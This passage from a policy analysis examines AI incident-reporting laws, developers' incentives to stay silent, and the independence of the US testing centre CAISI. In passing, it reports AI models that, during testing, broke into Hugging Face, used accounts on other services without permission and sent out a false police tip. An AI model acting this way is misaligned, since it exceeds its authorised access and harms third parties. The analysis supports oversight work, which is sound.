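| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Removes the doubt about unreleased models | No change, because there was no incident |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators could examine what OpenAI knew in May and June | No change |
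| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face and the German wiki's owners could learn sooner whose agents were responsible | No change |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The developer's records would survive a long delay | Could preserve the test transcripts for later inspection |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Less reason to delay telling an authority | Could encourage a voluntary report |
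| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Someone could question OpenAI's changes before tests resumed on 7 July | Little change, unless the authority already knows about the result |

Near-miss reporting would need a short deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report the 27 June alert, California's 15-day limit would have made the report due on 12 July, during the break-in. New York's 72-hour limit would have made it due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. The recipient would also have needed the power to stop the tests, or at least staff who could persuade OpenAI to stop them.

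The seven recommendations include no deadline for telling the victim. Better tracing of agents would help a victim that has already noticed an intrusion, but other victims would still depend on the developer to tell them. The October federal practices include a request that developers notify affected parties, which a law could make binding.

OpenAI's proposal is narrower than GovAI's. In August the company asked California to cover models in training and evaluation, but only for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would include the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the visa forms or the false police tip, because the models sent that information through channels open to the public.

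### What LawAI would add

Arnold and Llerena's proposal would close the main gap in the biological case. It would base reporting on what is most likely to improve the government's understanding of risk, including unexpected information and signs of advanced biological or hacking capabilities. The finding in the hypothetical would therefore qualify for reporting even without an incident.

They argue that lawmakers can set a broad trigger if the first report is short, and keep narrower triggers for more demanding disclosures. This would also address their main criticism of SB 53, which is that a developer must decide whether an event shows deception and increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though officials often need the report to decide those questions.

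Several of their other proposals address particular gaps:

- Minimum standards for risk assessments would stop a developer from avoiding the California summary by not assessing its model.
- Powers to make rules and investigate would let officials obtain the details that OpenAI kept outside the METR and Redwood investigation.
- Permission to share internal-use summaries would let a state send the biological finding to federal officials.
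- An agreement with the EU would let the AI Office pass on information that American officials lack.

Arnold and Llerena think deadlines could be relaxed for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on fixing the problem. Longer deadlines are reasonable for a full analysis but risky for the first warning. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) was still finding accounts on other services that its models had used without permission. The account owners needed to know quickly, even if an authority could wait for a complete explanation. A law could require a brief notice to victims and officials within days and allow weeks for the full analysis.

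### When a candid report becomes evidence

A more honest report can be more useful in court against the company that wrote it. Hoefer warns that a record of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A lawyer suing OpenAI would want to quote its admission that early signals could have triggered a faster response.

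OpenAI retained outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help its lawyers respond to the breach. This may let OpenAI claim legal privilege over some of the experts' work.

The objection is a weaker argument for having no reporting duty at all. Attorneys general and plaintiffs can demand the underlying logs and messages whether or not the company writes a report, and Alabama's subpoena came days before OpenAI published its own report. Staying silent helps a company mainly when nobody else knows about the incident, which is when a reporting duty is most useful.

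In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the law kept only the report out of court and left the original records available, Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in. But if the law protected everything the report mentioned, a developer could block victims' lawsuits over its worst conduct by describing that conduct in the report.

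The biological finding raises a different legal fear because there is no victim yet. If someone used the model in an attack two years later, the report would prove that the developer had known of the danger. A safe harbour could protect prompt reporting while leaving the developer responsible for what it did next, such as releasing the model without better safeguards.

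## What developers and public officials gain by reporting, acting or staying silent

A developer can often lawfully keep an alarming biological finding secret, and even one with a duty to report may decide that it loses less by staying silent. Officials who receive a report may also find it safer to do nothing. A reporting law has to change the incentives for both, but secrecy that makes a company more willing to report can also make it easier for officials to ignore the report.

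### When reporting is the cheaper choice

Suppose a developer cares only about money. Let R be what it loses by reporting, through a delayed release, leaks, and lawsuits that quote the report. If the developer stays silent, p is the probability that someone discovers this. The developer then pays a fine, F, and suffers a further loss, L, from added liability and lost trust. It reports when

R < p(F + L)

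The numbers are illustrative, but R = $50 million is plausible for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. If a new model would add 10% to that revenue, each day of delay costs about $2.7 million, so 18 days cost almost $50 million. If p is 0.2 and L is zero, the fine must exceed $250 million before reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent.

The table keeps L at zero and varies the rest. The $1 million fine is California's maximum per violation, and the $300 million fine is the EU's maximum, 3% of turnover, on a turnover of $10 billion.

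| Case | R | p | F | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | $50m | 0.2 | $1m | $0.2m | Silence |
| EU maximum | $50m | 0.2 | $300m | $60m | Reporting |
| Half the EU maximum | $50m | 0.2 | $150m | $30m | Silence |
| Half the EU maximum, more whistleblowers | $50m | 0.4 | $150m | $60m | Reporting |
| Half the EU maximum, safe harbour | $20m | 0.2 | $150m | $30m | Reporting |
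| California's maximum, both measures | $20m | 0.4 | $1m | $0.4m | Silence |

Even a company that was certain the state would catch it would rather pay a $1 million penalty than lose $50 million by reporting. Deterrence in California therefore depends on L, the company's other losses if it is caught, such as lawsuits and lost customers. If the chance of being caught, p, is 0.2, L would have to exceed $249 million. It could easily be that high if a hidden finding later contributed to deaths, but it might be almost nothing if nobody was ever hurt.

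In this example, an EU fine is large enough only if the Commission imposes more than five-sixths of the maximum. A daily fine can also be large enough, since $1 million a day passes $250 million after about eight months of silence. But where the law requires no report, as with most test results at the federal level, F is zero.

### Changing p and R

Whistleblowers raise p. Suppose ten employees know about a finding, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If better legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, p rises to about 40%, roughly the change shown in the table.

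The developer can undo this by telling fewer people. If only three employees know, p falls to about 14% even with the better protection. The assumption that employees decide independently is also doubtful, because they may encourage one another to report, or each may wait for someone else to do it.

A safe harbour lowers R by removing some liability, although it cannot prevent a leak or shorten a delay. It needs a reporting deadline, or a developer could stay silent until a journalist called and then claim protection. The chemical industry's audit programme similarly lowered R by capping what companies would pay if they came forward.

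Governments can also raise R by accident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators complained about an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) notes that the department relied on a rarely used power.

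If a model earns $1 billion a month and its developer thinks a candid report carries a 10% risk of a 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's, that risk alone adds about $63 million to R. Officials can't reduce this cost to zero, because they need the power to stop a dangerous model. But they could publish the conditions under which they would use that power, so that a developer with a worrying but manageable result would have less to fear.

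### What the inequality leaves out

The manager who decides whether to report may have a bonus that depends on a launch in March, while the shareholders pay any fine years later. The delay also makes the fine a weaker deterrent for the company itself. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $300 million fine five years away is worth about $186 million today. At p = 0.2, the expected cost is $37 million, which is no longer enough to make the company report.

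The inequality also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can avoid the fine by sending a report too vague to alarm anyone. This is probably the most serious omission, because higher fines for silence could produce more vague reports. The authority needs the right to see the underlying tests to distinguish these reports from complete ones.

The developer does not know p either. It may be higher for the most dangerous findings, because these are more likely to lead to harm that somebody investigates.

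Finally, the inequality counts harm to other people only if the developer expects to pay for it. It can still favour silence when silence saves a company $20 million and exposes thousands of people to an attack. It also leaves out the consciences of employees and executives, many of whom would not accept that result.

### The advantage of not knowing

A duty that starts when a developer learns of a risk gives the developer a reason not to test for it. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of producing an alarming result. Under California's maximum fine, a purely selfish developer would hide an alarming result and expect to lose $0.2 million. Adding 30% of that loss to the price of the test brings its expected cost to about $2.1 million.

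Under the EU maximum in the table, the same developer would report the bad result and lose $50 million, which raises the expected cost of the test to $17 million. If the test's information is worth $10 million to the developer, it runs the test under the lower fine but not under the higher one. The higher fine gives the developer a reason to report a bad result, but it also discourages the test that would find one.

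Kolt and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024. Evidence of it would be hard to find, because a company that skips a test produces no result to discover. Developers also have good reasons to test, such as finding faults before customers do, so the effect may be small for routine tests. It is likely to matter most for tests that could delay an important launch.

The usual reply is that a duty to report must come with a duty to test. The EU AI Act imposes both duties for the most capable models, while California's internal-use summaries depend on whether the developer has made an assessment.

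A duty to test also has to cover the quality of the tests. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how AI agents are evaluated, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A developer that wanted to avoid bad news could choose tests that satisfy the law but reveal little.

Government testing would leave less to developers' discretion. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release and to hand over information about their own safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

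Regular reporting of all results, as under the 2023 executive order, would help too. If a developer has to send its biology results every quarter, good or bad, one alarming score does not create a new duty.

### Why developers sometimes speak up

Developers have disclosed some of their own failures and asked for more regulation, although their incentives might seem to make this unlikely. Often, though, they could not have kept the failures secret for long. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced the attack, when investigators had good reason to look for the culprit. Admitting its role was still better than denying responsibility, but it is weak evidence that a company would reveal a test result nobody else could discover.

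Demonstrating a dangerous capability can both warn legislators and impress potential customers. In May 2026, Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of how its Mythos model finds software flaws, according to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A report that a company has lost control of its model has much less commercial appeal.

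Regulation can help a developer by binding its competitors. If a company fears that reporting will delay its launch while a rival stays silent, requiring both to report reduces the disadvantage. Large companies can also afford compliance costs that might strain a smaller competitor. And a respected government tester can reassure customers more convincingly than the company itself can.

OpenAI has repeatedly supported CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In June 2026, when the centre was still called CAISI, OpenAI asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the centre's testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI may have been sincere and may also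 have preferred dealing with technical staff it knew to dealing with national security officials who might delay its releases.

Some executives are probably worried about the technology itself. In September, Amodei and Altman supported slowing frontier development. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) welcomes their promises to outside evaluators but wants mandatory incident reporting and guaranteed access for auditors. He leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for such rules. He is right that a promise leaves the company in control, since a new chief executive could withdraw it.

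A company's motives matter less once its proposal is in writing, because legislators can check whether the proposed law would have required the company to report its own worst finding. OpenAI's federal plan might not have required OpenAI to do so.

### Why officials may do nothing

Public officials normally have no commercial stake in a model's launch, which is a strong reason to trust them with a finding, though not a guarantee. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an investigation into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. An investigation does not show that they did, but the possible conflict matters here because his department contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

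Even an impartial official may fear blame. If she delays a model and no attack follows, the developer can complain about lost revenue, and she can't prove that the delay saved anyone. If she allows the release, nobody complains unless there is an attack, and even then people will blame her only if they learn that she had been warned. Confidentiality encourages developers to report, but it also makes the public less likely to learn of the warning, which protects an official who ignores it.

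The American AI Security Act could make inaction even easier. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. If it did not finish in time, the developer could release the model, as under OpenAI's plan. A nervous official could therefore allow a release without signing anything. A better rule would require a named official to approve the release or explain in writing why the review was unfinished.

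Officials also serve political superiors. President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force report to him and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A junior official with an alarming result might reasonably wonder whether their superiors would welcome it.

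The administration has also voiced some support for safety. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in October that developers should tell the government about problems and that officials should be able to check companies' claims. He also said the goal was "to make sure that we continue to win" and to do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk. Winning and acting responsibly can conflict when a report gives officials a reason to hold back a leading American model.

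Military advantage creates another conflict. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is both dangerous and useful to it. An official might want to use the flaws for intelligence work before telling the companies that could repair them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in its testing programme. Withholding their names would make misuse harder to detect, although it is not evidence of misuse.

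Officials may leak a finding to win an argument with another department or to embarrass a company. Unnamed sources told reporters about the dispute over who should control CAISI's tests. Those leaks revealed politics rather than dangerous technical details, and the public benefited from them. A developer deciding whether to send its most sensitive results could still take them as a warning that those results might leak too.

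Finally, officials may depend on the companies they are supposed to check. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it has a reason to avoid offending developers. It also needs staff who understand frontier models, and many people with that expertise have worked for developers. Excluding them would leave the government with less expertise, so conflict-of-interest rules are better than a ban.

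Industry influence can be hard to prove. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers made contact. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The sequence looks like industry influence, but a transfer to prosecutors could also mean that officials took the case seriously, and outsiders can't tell which without the internal records.

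### CAISSI's money, leaders and independence

CAISSI is the federal body best placed to understand a developer's test results, but it has little money or authority. In November 2026, its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure for 2026, about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan. It puts British funding at almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. If CAISI also had to run the reporting office described in the 2024 coordinator proposal, the $8 million annual cost would use up most of its regular funding.

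CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent institute, NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

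Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a similar account from the news website The Information, which said that three senior officials would move and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official defended the plan, so the general direction seems well established, though the details rest on unnamed sources.

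Critics worry that political superiors could alter or soften findings to please the industry. The Associated Press gives no example, but outsiders would struggle to find one because the centre has largely stopped publishing its assessments. Cairncross and other officials told the centre in June to stop while they implemented Trump's executive order on testing.

Objections came from both parties. Republican senator Ted Budd supported a larger role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, Democratic representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt and the leadership changes.

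The halt was not complete. Khanna (2026) cites a July assessment, which NIST published on its website, in which CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. The assessment shows that officials can publish a serious finding about hacking when they choose to, but one case cannot show that they are willing to reveal dangers only in foreign models.

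### Could the White House make CAISSI stronger?

Some people think moving CAISSI closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted by The Information argued that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The case for the move is reasonable, because even correct findings are useless if nobody with power reads them.

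For example, Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked access to it in June, but that the results had little influence. The president's advisers and several business leaders competed to shape the decision, and nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A director with an office in the White House might at least have been present when the decision was made.

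A testing institute can be close to political leaders and still do useful work, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none from CAISI, the US body. Some of CAISI's findings may have been too sensitive to include, but the difference is still notable because CAISI tests models from its own country.

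Closeness between staff and their political superiors is more dangerous when those superiors can also block publication. A White House adviser could receive a bad result, disagree with it and prevent anyone else from seeing it. Staff would be safer if the law let them send their original assessment to someone outside the president's control, along with any political decision about how to respond.

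Congress could also give the centre a firmer legal basis. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise annual funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. More money would pay for better tests, but the bill would need separate provisions to require anyone to act on the results.

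### Making officials answer for a secret finding

Several remedies could make it harder for officials to suppress a report. Each involves showing all or part of the finding to more people, so their effects on R differ.

| Remedy | How it discourages inaction | Effect on the developer's R |
|---|---|---|
| Two recipients | One can act or object if the other does nothing | Raises the risk of a leak |
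| Notice to legislators | Political opponents can ask what officials did | Raises the risk of a leak or a public hearing |
| Delayed publication | Officials know that the public will eventually learn of their decision | Small if the notice omits technical details and the company's name |
| Audits of the authority | Someone compares the warnings received with the action taken | Small if a few cleared auditors read the files on site |

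Reporting to two recipients helps only if they are independent of each other. CAISSI and the NSA both answer to the president, so reporting to both gives little protection against political pressure. The same problem affects the bill described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). It would have the defence secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The Pentagon also buys their models, which gives it a further reason to want them in service.

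A state attorney general or the EU's AI Office would be more independent of Washington, but adding either as a second recipient would increase the risk of leaks. If each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking, a second one raises the risk to almost 10%. If a leak would cost the developer $200 million, the second recipient adds $9.5 million to R. A developer could reduce the risk by sending one recipient the full tests and the other only a short notice that a severe finding exists.

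Notice to legislators works best when the opposition controls at least one chamber, as Democrats will from January 2027. Opposition members have a reason to question officials, although they may exaggerate a finding for political advantage. The notice should also be automatic, so that no official can delay it, as one did with the 2019 complaint.

On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration before answering questions from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Agencies also need White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. A developer's discussions with officials about its own test result might be privileged, though the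 result itself is not obviously so. A company with large military contracts would probably hesitate to give Congress anything the order might cover.

With delayed publication, the authority could wait perhaps six months after a severe finding, then announce when it received the report and when it acted. It could publish these dates even for a pathogen design, whose method might have to stay secret permanently.

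A legal duty to publish may not keep reports public. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office must put its annual reports to Congress online, but in 2026 it moved them behind a system that requires a Defense Department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) reports that critics called the move part of a wider effort to reduce oversight, after cuts of about 74% to the office's staff and nearly 80% to its budget. The security concern is plausible, but it does not explain why officials couldn't publish shorter versions.

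Lawsuits are a slow way to make officials release information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents about its voluntary testing system from the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement in September that followed a lawsuit. A law on AI findings could instead set a publication date and require officials to get a judge's approval to postpone it.

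Auditors with security clearances could review material that cannot be published. They could check when each finding arrived, who read it, whether anyone changed the technical staff's assessment, and what happened next.

The auditor should work outside the agencies that receive the reports. The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, but would place it inside CISA. The board could study why an attack succeeded, but it would be badly placed to decide whether CISA had ignored a warning. It would also investigate only after an incident. An audit of the authority should include warnings that officials ignored without harm resulting, because otherwise those officials would look as careful as the ones who acted.
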